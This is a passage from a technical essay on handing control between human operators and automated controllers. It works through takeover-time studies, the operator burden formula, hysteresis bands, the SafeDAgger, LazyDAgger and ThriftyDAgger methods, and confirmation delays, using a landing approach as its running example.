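Engineers reduce the jump with *bumpless transfer*, which matches the two parties' commands before authority changes. This is fairly easy when control returns to the machine. Many controllers contain an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors. While the pilot is flying, the software can keep adjusting that total so the controller's output equals the pilot's command. When the controller takes over, it starts from the pilot's last rudder position and moves gradually towards its own.

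Hespanha and Morse instead have all the controllers feed one shared integrator. Each controller sets only how fast the command changes, so a switch changes that rate without making the command jump. Their proof of stability still requires switching to be slow on average.

Software cannot reset a pilot in the same way, but motors can move the pedals along with the controller's commands, so they are already at 3 degrees when the pilot takes over. Alternatively, the system can add the 3-degree difference to the pilot's command and let it fade. If it fades with a time constant of one second, 1.1 degrees remain after one second and 0.15 after three. While the difference fades, the rudder doesn't quite match the pedals. If authority changed every tenth of a second, only about 10% of the difference would fade before the next switch.

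*Multiple Controller Switching Concept for Human-Machine Shared Control of Lane Keeping Assist* also uses a switching rule to shift authority gradually between two steering controllers. An energy function guarantees the stability of the whole system, including the driver model.

Bumpless transfer assumes that the outgoing command is a good starting point. If the controller hands over because its crosswind estimate is inaccurate, its 3 degrees of rudder may be wrong, and a smooth handover would keep part of that error in the command while the pilot tries to correct it.

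## What each change of control costs the human

Software can match the two commands at the moment of a handover, but the pilot still has to notice that authority has changed, work out what the aircraft is doing, make a first input and bring the aircraft back under steady control. This takes time at every handover, however briefly the pilot then has control.

Most measurements come from drivers taking over from automated cars, usually in simulators. In a smaller set of experiments, some with pilots, control of a task switched back and forth between human and machine on a schedule.

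### From the alert to the first input

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps a driver takes after an alert: perceiving it, interpreting the situation, choosing a response, moving hands and feet back to the controls, and finally steering or braking. Takeover time runs from the alert, or from the hazard if there is no alert, to the driver's intervention.

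Researchers disagree about when to stop timing a driver's takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that some stop when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, while others wait for a deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input because the time drivers need to return to the controls hardly varies between scenarios, and the movement may be mostly reflex. However, a deliberate input shows only that the driver has started to act.

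Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, so the two seconds assumed in the landing example is a little short. Much of the spread reflects urgency. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in non-urgent ones, and the longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Takeover time therefore depends on when people choose to act as well as how quickly they can.

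The table gives the average differences Zhang and colleagues found across the experiments that compared two conditions directly. The figure for expecting the request is based on at most five studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system's limit | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 seconds |
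| Expecting the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 seconds |

The last two rows suggest that chatter could make each takeover quicker, because by the fifth handover in a minute a pilot has had practice and expects another. However, the experiments behind the table mostly compared a first takeover with a second one, not with a fifth a few seconds later.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest people take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over in non-urgent conditions after either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, which also reports the researchers' advice to design for the range and not just the average.

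Some people never complete the first step. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, describes six participants who kept moving a joystick throughout their trials even though the automation was doing the task. The display showed the automatic mode in four ways, and a different tone had sounded at the start.

### From the first input to steady control

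A driver who has turned the wheel may still be steering badly. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long the poor steering lasts, using data from 37 experienced drivers in a moving-base simulator. The drivers were on a motorway with gentle curves, and the automation controlled speed and steering. In one drive it switched off after every six minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds. The driver then had control for at least a minute.

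For about the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. Corrections then rose sharply, and the car's position in the lane varied more. Steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. The same pattern appeared at later handovers in the same drive, so a little practice did not remove it. Drivers kept a steadier gaze and made more steering corrections when handovers came at regular intervals.

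These times are not directly comparable with the 2.72-second average, because most of the studies behind it gave drivers something they had to react to. Merat and colleagues' drivers had no immediate reason to steer when the automation switched off, so the first 10 seconds may partly reflect that the car was already well placed in its lane. The figures are also group averages over five-second blocks, so they don't show how quickly the best drivers recovered. Still, the gap between starting to steer and steering steadily was far longer than a typical takeover time.

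A driver who is aware of the surroundings can still take back control badly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews studies in which drivers with higher awareness put their hands back on the wheel sooner. In other studies, higher awareness did not reliably improve the rest of the takeover, such as how hard drivers braked or how close they came to a collision. The paper concludes that mental load and spare mental capacity matter more for the quality of a takeover.

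On real roads too, drivers often brake or steer before the automation has disengaged. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation, which requires the driver to supervise constantly. They then examined 6,206 in which the driver was only keeping to a lane or following another car. Where the driver braked or steered, the first input came before the automation had disengaged in 65.6% of cases.

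The danger often peaked after the change of control. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the change than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the change.

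Many of these drivers probably intervened because they were getting too close, and any driver needs time to slow a car, so the change of control did not necessarily cause the narrower margin. But a switching rule that returned control when the driver first touched the brake would often do so before the margin had stopped shrinking.

### Switching on a schedule

Aviation researchers began to study repeated switching because of a proposal called adaptive automation, in which a computer takes over some of a pilot's tasks when the pilot is overloaded and gives them back later. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, warned that such a system could oscillate. When the automation took over a task, the pilot's workload would fall and the task would go back to the pilot. The effort of regaining manual control could then raise the workload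 enough to trigger the automation again, so switching could cause more switching even without noise in the measurements.

An earlier experiment found little reason to worry about occasional changes. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 non-pilots on a desktop flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol on target, watched engine gauges and managed fuel. Each 30-minute session had ten minutes of fully manual work, ten with one task automated and ten more of fully manual work. A control group had no automation.

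Automating one task improved performance on the others, mainly in the early sessions. Parasuraman and colleagues found no evidence that performance suffered on the return to manual control, but they compared averages over ten-minute blocks. If a participant tracked badly for the first 10 seconds after regaining a task, the average would barely change, because those seconds make up less than 2% of the block.

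Scallen and colleagues tested much shorter cycles with six qualified pilots, who averaged 3,708 flying hours. Three mainly flew small aircraft, two were military pilots and one worked for an airline. The pilots sat in a fixed aircraft shell and did three tasks at once: keeping a moving cursor on a target with a flightstick, switching fuel pumps to keep two tanks at the right level, and resetting lights and gauges that strayed from normal.

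Only the tracking task switched between pilot and automation. They alternated in turns of 15, 30 or 60 seconds, with the length fixed within each trial. Each pilot completed nine five-minute trials, one for each combination of the three turn lengths and three levels of tracking difficulty. The display changed whenever the automation took over. The automation failed early 10% of the time, so the pilots had to monitor it.

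Contrary to the researchers' expectation, pilots tracked best with 15-second turns, with significantly lower error than with 60-second turns. Turn length made no detectable difference to fuel management or gauge monitoring. Pilots reported more time pressure and mental effort with the shortest turns, but these differences fell just short of the usual 5% significance level (p-values of 0.06 and 0.08). Scallen and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off in which pilots tracked better by working harder.

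When Scallen and colleagues analyzed only the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, turn length had no effect on tracking error. The overall difference in error must therefore have arisen later in the longer turns, as manual tracking got worse. Pilots with 15-second turns gave up the task before that decline began. The experiment therefore supports relieving a pilot often during a demanding manual task, provided the automation can do it well. It gives much less support to the idea that the switches were harmless, because every condition included them and no trial used continuous manual control.

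Five of the six pilots answered the full questionnaire afterwards. Most agreed that automating the tracking task reduced their workload, but they found the changes of control moderately distracting. Three said they could not track at their best immediately after an automated turn, though two of them said they recovered fairly quickly. Scallen and colleagues do not report which turn length the pilots preferred. In a preliminary study, pilots had complained that very short cycles made it hard to regain manual control.

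The abstract concludes that "excessively short cycles of automation prove disruptive", which seems inconsistent with the tracking results. The pilots' comments support this conclusion better than their scores do. With only six participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate decline in performance on the fuel or monitoring tasks. Scallen and colleagues nevertheless recommended a minimum time before control of a task could switch again.

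More recently, Rowan concluded from three experiments that workload stays raised for a while after a task changes between manual and automatic control. Each experiment had 40 participants and used a later version of the same kind of multi-task simulation. The participants in the second experiment were mostly military officers studying at a naval graduate school, not a sample of pilots.

*Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) compared abrupt and gradual changes in robotic assistance for operators who used both hands to move tiny objects with magnets. Abrupt switching between levels of assistance gave the least smooth motion of the methods tested. It was still faster than a fixed level of assistance, with average completion times of 19.35 and 21.58 seconds respectively, but operators finished in 13.68 seconds when the level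 changed gradually. Their overall workload score was also 35.9% lower with gradual changes than with abrupt ones.

### Adding up the operator's time

Hoque and colleagues combine the cost of switching and the cost of acting in one formula. They define the burden on the operator as

B = L·C + D.

C is the expected number of switches per episode. D is the expected number of actions the operator takes. L is the latency of each switch, which covers the time to interrupt other work, take the controls and understand the situation. The unit of time is the duration of one action.

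Each intervention involves two changes of control, a handover and a return. If an operator takes control ten times for two actions each, C is 20 and the burden is 20L + 20. If the operator instead takes control twice for ten actions each, C is 4 and the burden is 4L + 20. The operator performs 20 actions either way, but the shorter turns add 16L to the burden.

In the landing example, one action lasts a tenth of a second, so a two-second takeover gives L = 20. Ten short interventions then occupy the pilot for 420 units, or 42 seconds, while two long ones take 100 units, or 10 seconds. This assumes that a return takes the pilot as long as a handover, which is probably an overestimate, since the pilot only has to let go and check that the controller is flying properly.

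Longer turns often require more human actions, which can cancel the saving. If one method has C₁ switches and D₁ actions, and another has fewer switches C₂ but more actions D₂, the method with fewer switches is less of a burden when

L > (D₂ − D₁)/(C₁ − C₂).

For instance, if the two long interventions needed 30 actions each instead of ten, their burden would be 4L + 60. They would still be the better choice if L were more than 2.5 actions (40/16). In the landing example, that is a quarter of a second, far less than any pilot needs to take over.

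The formula also shows that a pilot can't realistically be expected to keep up with chatter. With independent noise, the landing example had about 160 switches and 95 steps of pilot control. That makes a burden of 3,295 units, or about five and a half minutes of work in a one-minute approach. Even if returns added no work, the total would be nearly three minutes.

At 16 switches a minute, the lowest rate calculated for the landing example, the burden is about 42 seconds. That fits into the minute, but the pilot would spend 32 of those seconds changing over and only 9.5 flying.

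Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can pause while control changes hands. A robot folding cloth can wait for its operator, so the delay L takes up only the operator's time. On a landing approach, the same delay also adds to the error the pilot must correct. The formula also leaves out the quality of the operator's actions. An unsteady correction five seconds after a handover counts the same as a good one a minute later. Adding the 35 to 40 seconds of stabilisation to L would not fix this, because the driver is already steering during that time and D counts those actions.

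L is unlikely to be constant either. It should fall if the operator expects the handover and rise if the operator has picked up a phone. Operators may also change their behaviour to avoid handovers. In Merat and colleagues' eye-tracking drive, about half of the drivers had learned by the third switch-off to keep the automation on by watching the road.

### How long a useful turn needs to be

The shortest useful turn depends on what the human has to do in it. A single three-second correction plus the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds comes to just under six seconds, which raises the earlier minimum of five.

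A designer has to allow for slower people too. In one urgent scenario that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers with no other task needed an average of 3.52 seconds to take over in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. Two standard deviations above that average is 5.9 seconds, and adding a three-second correction makes the turn about nine seconds long. Takeover times have a long upper tail, so some drivers would need even longer.

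Merat and colleagues' results suggest that the human should keep control for at least 35 or 40 seconds if the aim is to regain steady control before giving it back. Returning control 15 seconds after a handover would interrupt their drivers when their steering was most variable. On a one-minute approach, a 40-second period of human control would leave time for only one full handover. These periods may also need an upper limit, since Scallen and colleagues' pilots tracked worse in the later part of longer ones.

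The experiments with 15-second and 40-second figures tested different people, and also differed in how long those people had been away from the task. Scallen and colleagues' pilots had never been away from the tracking task for more than a minute, and they were busy in the same cockpit throughout. The drivers had done no steering for up to six minutes. A pilot experiencing chatter is more like Scallen and colleagues' pilots than the drivers, which suggests that recovery might take less than 40 seconds. But Scallen and colleagues switched control on a regular schedule, whereas a learned controller defers when it has trouble flying the aircraft. The pilot would then receive the aircraft unexpectedly, perhaps already off course.

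Neither experiment included turns of only a few seconds. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, a 2025 simulator study, had each driver take over nine times, but always after at least 30 seconds of automated driving. Wang and Zhou's road recordings cannot supply the missing data, because their method bridged interruptions of less than a second and removed rapidly repeated changes as artefacts. The cloth-folding trials did include human turns of about one action, but the robot in those trials could wait.

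These figures are therefore rough starting values for an expert pilot in a real cockpit. Training and a hand already on the controls could shorten the takeover, while an aircraft that responds slowly could lengthen the time to steady flight. The studies by Parasuraman and colleagues and by Scallen and colleagues measured errors in simplified tasks, and neither timed how long a pilot took to stabilise an aircraft. To set a minimum time for a pilot to keep control during landing, engineers would need to hand approaches to pilots at irregular moments in a realistic simulator, vary the time in control from about 2 to 40 seconds, and measure how far the aircraft strayed each time.

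## Hysteresis bands with separate thresholds for handover and return

Even a short correction takes a pilot about six seconds, and a single threshold on a noisy score usually switches control sooner than that. The simplest remedy is to use two thresholds. The controller hands control to the pilot when its score falls below the lower threshold and takes it back only when the score rises above the higher one. The gap between them is the *hysteresis band*. While the score is inside the band, whoever has control keeps it.

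Household thermostats work the same way. One set to 20 degrees might start the boiler at 19.5 and stop it at 20.5, so small draughts don't keep switching it on and off.

### A rule with a memory

Suppose the handover threshold in the landing example stays at 0.80 and the return threshold is 0.90. The rule then has two states:

- While the controller has authority, a score below 0.80 gives authority to the pilot. Any other score changes nothing.
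- While the pilot has authority, a score above 0.90 returns authority to the controller. Any other score changes nothing.

At a score of 0.85, who has authority depends on the score's previous value. The controller has authority if the score has just fallen from 0.95, and the pilot has it if the score has just risen from 0.75. A single-threshold rule needs only the current score, but this rule also needs a record of who has authority. That record needs a starting value, because an approach may begin with the score inside the band. The pilot can't work out who has control from the score alone, and may be confused unless the cockpit displays it.

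The memory should record who actually has authority, including after the pilot takes control unprompted. Even then, the band won't keep the pilot in control if they override the machine while the score is above the return threshold.

### How the band handles noise

With independent noise, each score has a 15.9% chance of falling below 0.80 and the same chance of exceeding 0.90, so whoever has control has a 15.9% chance of losing it at each step. This produces about 95 switches over the minute, compared with 160 for the single threshold. The average turn lasts 0.63 seconds, and about 4% of the pilot's turns last at least the two seconds needed to take over.

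In general, if p is the chance that a score falls below the handover threshold and q is the chance that it exceeds the return threshold, the long-run rate is

2pq/(p + q)

switches per step. The pilot has control for a fraction p/(p + q) of the time. The table applies these formulas to the landing example.

| Handover below | Return above | Switches a minute | Pilot's share of the time | Pilot's average turn |
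|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 160 | 16% | 0.12 seconds |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 95 | 50% | 0.63 seconds |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 24 | 13% | 0.63 seconds |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 24 | 87% | 4.4 seconds |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 14 | 50% | 4.4 seconds |

The band also changes how long each party flies. Raising the return threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the pilot's time in control from about 9.5 to 30 seconds, because the pilot must wait for an unusually high score. Lowering the handover threshold has the opposite effect and leaves the controller flying at scores where a single decision would favour the pilot. Two bands of equal width can therefore produce the same number of switches but very different workloads, as the third and fourth rows show.

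A band works much better when the score moves slowly. Independent scores typically change by 0.07 per step, so one step can carry the score most of the way across a band 0.10 wide. When neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.95, the typical change is 0.016, and the score takes many steps to cross the band. The band then cuts the rate from 37 switches a minute to about 8, and each turn lasts more than seven seconds on average. With a correlation of 0.99, the band cuts the rate from 16 switches a minute to about 2.

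### Choosing the width

Noise alone can't move control back and forth if the band is wider than twice the largest error. Suppose noise never moves the measured score by more than n from its underlying value. A handover at 0.80 then means that the underlying value was below 0.80 + n, and a return at 0.90 means that it was above 0.90 − n. Between the two, the underlying value must have risen by at least 0.10 − 2n, which is positive if n is less than 0.05.

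The same arithmetic applies to de Priester and Sanfelice's simulation, in which an object got stuck between two targets. The measured position had an error of 0.3. If the rule changed policy only when the measured position was more than 0.35 past the middle, the object would change direction at most once and then reach a target.

Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so a designer has to accept some false switches or reduce the noise first. Smoothing and a band work better together. Averaging ten scores still left 86 switches a minute in haze, where the average score is exactly at the threshold. If control returned only above 0.85, the smoothed score would have to rise more than three standard deviations, which would happen about once every four minutes.

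The return threshold also has to be low enough that the controller's score regularly reaches it in good conditions. Once the haze clears and the average score is back at 0.85, the smoothed score reaches 0.85 within a couple of seconds. With a return threshold of 0.90, the pilot would typically wait about four minutes for the return, but the approach lasts only one minute. Smoothing lengthens the wait because it removes the high scores that would otherwise have triggered a return.

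A band also helps with the drifting controller, which undoes each of the pilot's corrections. Suppose the controller's score falls evenly from 1 on the centreline to 0.80 at 5 metres, so that it passes 0.90 at 2.5 metres. The pilot receives control at 5 metres, starts correcting at 6 and returns control at 2.5, after 5.5 seconds. Under the controller, the aircraft then takes five seconds to drift back out to 5 metres. Authority changes about 11 times a minute instead of nearly 40. That is close to the rate with a four-second average, but the aircraft strays only 6 metres from the centreline instead of 7. The cycle continues because the band doesn't stop the controller from drifting.

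### Scale-independent hysteresis

A fixed band suits a score that always lies between 0 and 1, but control engineers often compare quantities with no natural limit, such as the accumulated prediction errors of several models of a machine, each with its own controller. *Control Using Logic-Based Switching* (Morse, 1995) describes a rule that keeps the current controller until its model's accumulated error exceeds the smallest error among the models by a fixed margin. Morse explains that engineers added the margin "to prevent unbounded chatter".

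Morse gives conditions under which this rule eventually stops switching. Each error signal must settle to a limit or grow towards infinity, and at least one must stay bounded however the controllers are switched. In practice, noise makes accumulated errors grow without end. Discounting old errors keeps the signals bounded, but then switching is not guaranteed to stop.

Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, study a version that uses a ratio instead of a fixed margin. Applied to a machine and a human with accumulated errors E_M and E_H, their rule would hand over when

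E_M ≥ (1 + h)E_H

and return authority when

E_H ≥ (1 + h)E_M.

The constant h sets the width of the band. If h = 1, the machine keeps control until its error is twice the human's. Engineers call the rule *scale-independent* because multiplying both errors by the same positive number doesn't change any decision.

For m candidates, Hespanha and colleagues prove that the number of switches N in any interval satisfies

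N ≤ 1 + m + m·ln(R)/ln(1 + h).

R is the ratio of any one candidate's error at the end of the interval to the smallest error at the start. The bound is tightest for the candidate with the smallest final error. If R is 10 and there are two candidates, the rule can switch at most 14 times with h = 0.5 and at most 9 times with h = 1.

The proof tracks a candidate's error during its turn in control. A candidate gains control when its error is the smallest and loses control when its error is 1 + h times the smallest. Errors only accumulate, so the others cannot have fallen in the meantime, and the candidate's own error must have grown by a factor of at least 1 + h. This growth multiplies over repeated turns, so a limit on total growth also limits the number of turns.

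Real systems usually discount old errors, and Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, in *Bounds on the Number of Switchings with Scale-Independent Hysteresis*, show that this leads to an average dwell time. If past errors fade to about a third every T seconds, the average dwell time is

τ = T·ln(1 + h)/m.

With two candidates, T = 10 seconds and h = 1, τ is about 3.5 seconds. Raising τ to the 5.13 seconds that Kaustubh and colleagues calculated for their simulated driver would require a T of about 15 seconds. More noise allows larger bursts of switches but doesn't shorten τ. The rule sets no minimum time for a controller to stay in control, so it can still replace a rapidly failing one at once.

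These guarantees don't carry over to a band on a raw confidence score. The theorem requires signals that change continuously and, after rescaling, never fall, but a confidence score can jump in either direction. The result with discounting also requires at least one candidate whose error stays bounded. In a handover, nobody can measure the pilot's errors while the controller is flying, so a designer would need a model that predicts them.

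### From SafeDAgger to LazyDAgger

In robot learning, the band grew out of attempts to save an expert's time. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car from camera images by imitating an expert. An earlier method, DAgger, required the expert to supply the right action in every situation the network encountered. Zhang and Cho's version, SafeDAgger, calls on the expert only when its classifier predicts too large a difference between the network's steering and the expert's.

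Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that about 20% of the initial examples counted as unsafe. With this rule in place, a network trained only on recorded driving completed its test laps. The expert drove 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% of the time in traffic.

Those percentages don't show how often control changed. The simulator ran at 30 steps a second, so 7.1% of a minute is 128 steps. That could be one turn of about four seconds or 128 separate turns of one step each. The number of handovers made little difference in these tests, because the expert was a program that could take over instantly.

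Hoque and colleagues designed LazyDAgger for human experts, who lose time with every switch. It uses SafeDAgger's classifier to hand over control when the predicted gap between the robot's action and the human's exceeds a threshold. Once the human is acting, the robot can compare the human's action with the one it would have taken. It takes back control when this observed gap falls below a second threshold, which is normally stricter than the first.

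LazyDAgger changes the signal because a classifier error in SafeDAgger can end a human's turn after a single step, even if the robot is still about to do the wrong thing. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the human's actions, so the robot learns from a wider range of situations.

The table compares the switching results. The percentages show how far LazyDAgger reduced switching relative to SafeDAgger.

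| Task | Operator | LazyDAgger's return threshold | Change in switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) | Program | One-tenth of the handover threshold | −79% |
| Simulated two-legged walker (Walker2D) | Program | One-tenth of the handover threshold | −56% |
| Simulated four-legged robot (Ant) | Program | Half the handover threshold | −46% |
| Cloth folding with a real robot arm | Human | Equal to the handover threshold | 53 to 21 (−60%) |

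In the cloth trials, LazyDAgger succeeded eight times and SafeDAgger twice. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that wide would arise about 2% of the time. The human also took more actions with LazyDAgger, 43 (about four per turn) compared with 34 with SafeDAgger.

### What reduced the switching

The cloth experiment is the best known of these results, but it didn't test a hysteresis band because Hoque and colleagues set the two thresholds equal. They report that both methods used the same criterion for requesting help but different signals for returning control. The trials therefore support checking the human's actual actions before returning control, but they don't show whether separate thresholds would have helped further.

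Part of the drop from 53 switches to 21 also comes from SafeDAgger's longer trials. Its ten trials included 142 human and robot actions in total, compared with 90 for LazyDAgger. LazyDAgger therefore reduced switches per action by about 38%, compared with 60% for total switches. Both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the robot didn't ask for help when it needed to, which no rule for returning control can fix.

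The three locomotion simulations did include a band, but they also changed the return signal and added noise, and the handover threshold could differ too. SafeDAgger used Zhang and Cho's 20% rule, while Hoque and colleagues started from that threshold and tuned LazyDAgger's upwards to reduce switching. A higher threshold usually reduces switching with or without a band.

Two further tests in the LazyDAgger paper partly separate these effects. In the first, Hoque and colleagues went back to using the classifier for returns, and the robot learned less well in two of the three simulations and about equally well in Walker2D. This variant lost the band as well as the observed signal, because the classifier only predicts whether the gap exceeds the handover threshold. In the second, they removed the noise, and performance fell in all three simulations. For both variants, the published comparison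 covers rewards and the number of expert actions, but not how often control switched.

The other test used nine combinations of handover and return thresholds for each simulated robot. Stricter return thresholds improved performance somewhat and gave the expert more work, but the results were less sensitive to the return threshold than to the handover threshold. This suggests that the width of the band was not the main reason for the improvement, at least over the range tested. Counting switches at several band widths, with everything else fixed, would settle the question.

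An aircraft differs even more from these robots. Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can wait, so the robot always has a deliberate human action to compare with its own. But a pilot who has just received control may leave the pedals centred for two seconds while working out what is happening. If the controller's own command is also near the centre, the gap between the two is small, and the rule returns control before the pilot has done anything.

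The comparison could also fail in the opposite direction and keep the pilot in control for longer than necessary, because a pilot who is still steering unsteadily will disagree with a controller that is working well. An aircraft would need some way to tell deliberate input from unsteady input or none before it could count agreement between pilot and controller as evidence for a return.

### ThriftyDAgger and stricter tests for return

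In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot hands control to a human when either novelty or risk is high enough. The method measures novelty by how much five separately trained networks disagree about the next action, and risk as the estimated chance that the robot will fail to complete the task. The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its estimated risk is low.

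The designer chooses a budget, such as asking for help in 1% of steps, and the method sets the thresholds from past data. With that budget, the robot hands over control when its risk score is among the highest 1% it has encountered, and control can return only after the score falls below the median. The width of the band depends on the spread of the robot's scores, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

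A budget limits how often the robot asks but doesn't ensure that each turn is useful. If the landing controller used the same percentiles for its confidence score, it would hand over below about 0.73 and take control back above 0.85. With independent noise, switches would drop to about 12 a minute, but the pilot's turns would last only two steps on average. The comparison with the human's actions could lengthen those turns if the pilot had time to act.

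Hoque and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder, with a human helping through a keyboard. Each trained robot then made 20 attempts with help available.

| Method | Successes | Interventions | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 17 of 20 | 81 | 396 |
| LazyDAgger | 11 of 20 | 30 | 290 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 20 of 20 | 27 | 426 |
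| Human decides when to intervene | 20 of 20 | 23 | 342 |

LazyDAgger had a genuine band here, with the return threshold at a quarter of the handover threshold. It reduced interventions by 63% compared with SafeDAgger but succeeded less often, the reverse of the cloth result. The band may not explain the lower success rate, because LazyDAgger's handover threshold was nearly twice as high as SafeDAgger's, so the robot tolerated larger predicted errors before asking for help. The robots had also learned from different training data.

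ThriftyDAgger needed about as many interventions as LazyDAgger and succeeded every time, which suggests that the timing of requests mattered more than keeping them rare. Its human turns lasted about 16 actions each, compared with 10 for LazyDAgger and 5 for SafeDAgger. When Hoque and colleagues removed the novelty measure, successes fell to 12 of 20, and removing the risk measure instead lowered them to 18. Hoque and colleagues didn't test a version with both measures but no hysteresis band.

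Their user study gives better evidence about the people involved. Ten participants each looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game between requests for help. The figures are averages per participant over a 350-step session.

| Method | Interventions | Completed robot tasks | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
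| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants reported less frustration and mental demand with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger, whose robots repeatedly requested help in very similar situations. This supports the idea that fewer, longer interventions are easier on people who have other work to do. But the robots could wait, as in the cloth trials. In the ring task, the simulation paused until the human pressed a key, partly so that the software wouldn't record a lack of input as an expert action, a mistake that a return rule could make in flight.

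### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent work focuses on when to ask. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that uncertainty is a poor guide to this, because a robot can be uncertain where it performs well and confident where it is about to crash. They train a score to predict when an expert would intervene, and the robot hands over control when this score is among its highest 5%. As in LazyDAgger, it takes control back when its action is close enough to the expert's.

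In a driving simulator, a car trained this way completed 82% of its test routes alone, compared with 58% for one trained with ThriftyDAgger. Each method had the same budget of 2,000 steps involving the expert, which was a trained neural network. No trials were run with people. The expert intervened in 24% of steps with the new method and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, but Cai and colleagues don't report how many separate turns those steps formed. The experiment therefore shows that the learned score produces better training data, but not whether it reduces chatter.

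*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a human who decides both when to take control and when to return it, using a different criterion for each. The human takes over once the robot's accumulated error passes a tolerance, and keeps control until it is safe to give it back. A higher tolerance means a later intervention. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* also uses conditions that depend on who has control, and derives them from the costs of acting and switching.

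Another variation makes the thresholds less abrupt. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses two thresholds to decide how readily a robot should learn while a person is physically interacting with it, not who should control it. When a signal crosses a threshold, the robot has a chance of changing state at each step, and that chance increases with the signal's distance past the threshold. A brief, slight crossing will usually have no effect, while a large one triggers a change almost immediately.

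## Confirmation delays and minimum dwell times

A hysteresis band has no time requirement, so a single extreme score can still change who is flying. Timers address this by delaying switches. A *confirmation delay* requires the score to stay low for a set time before the controller hands over, which prevents unnecessary handovers. After a switch, a *dwell time* keeps authority where it is for a set time, whatever the score does, so that each turn is long enough to be useful.

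### Waiting before a switch

Suppose the controller in the landing example hands over only after five low scores in a row, which takes half a second. If the noise is independent, each score has a probability p = 0.159 of falling below 0.80. The average number of steps before k low scores arrive in a row is

(1 − pᵏ)/((1 − p)pᵏ).

For k = 5, the first false handover comes after about 11,800 steps, or 20 minutes. If a single low score triggers a handover, the first false one comes after about 0.6 seconds. On a one-minute approach, the five-score rule would give the pilot control unnecessarily about once in 20 approaches.

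The rule still reacts quickly to a serious problem. If the average score drops to 0.70, almost 98% of scores fall below the threshold, and the handover comes after about 0.5 seconds, during which the aircraft travels less than 40 metres. The table gives the same calculation for other delays and includes the patch of haze, where the average score equals the threshold.

| Low scores required in a row | Average time to a false handover | Delay if the average drops to 0.70 | Delay if the average drops to 0.80 |
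|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| 10 | Over 4 months | 1.1 seconds | 3.4 minutes |

Requiring one more score before a handover makes false handovers about six times rarer and delays the response to a large drop by only about a tenth of a second. But with ten scores required, the controller would usually fly the whole approach through the haze, where the drop is small, without handing over.

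These figures depend heavily on the noise being independent. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.95, the score spends the same share of time below the threshold but in longer spells, averaging five steps. Five low scores in a row would then occur several times a minute. Screening out such spells would take a delay well over the two seconds that a fluctuation takes to fade, and this would slow the response to a real failure by the same amount.

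The rule can also miss an intermittent fault, because one high score resets the count. A camera that fails for 0.4 seconds out of every 0.5 would never produce five low scores in a row. Designers can instead require four low scores out of the last five, which allows for one high score but causes more false handovers.

A confirmation delay also does not give the pilot enough time to take over. If the machine takes back control after five high scores in a row, a pilot who receives control by mistake keeps it for about 0.9 seconds on average, less than half the time needed.

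### Holding control after a switch

A five-second dwell time after every switch could replace the confirmation delay. The rule then does not use the score until the timer expires, when it returns to the single threshold of 0.80.

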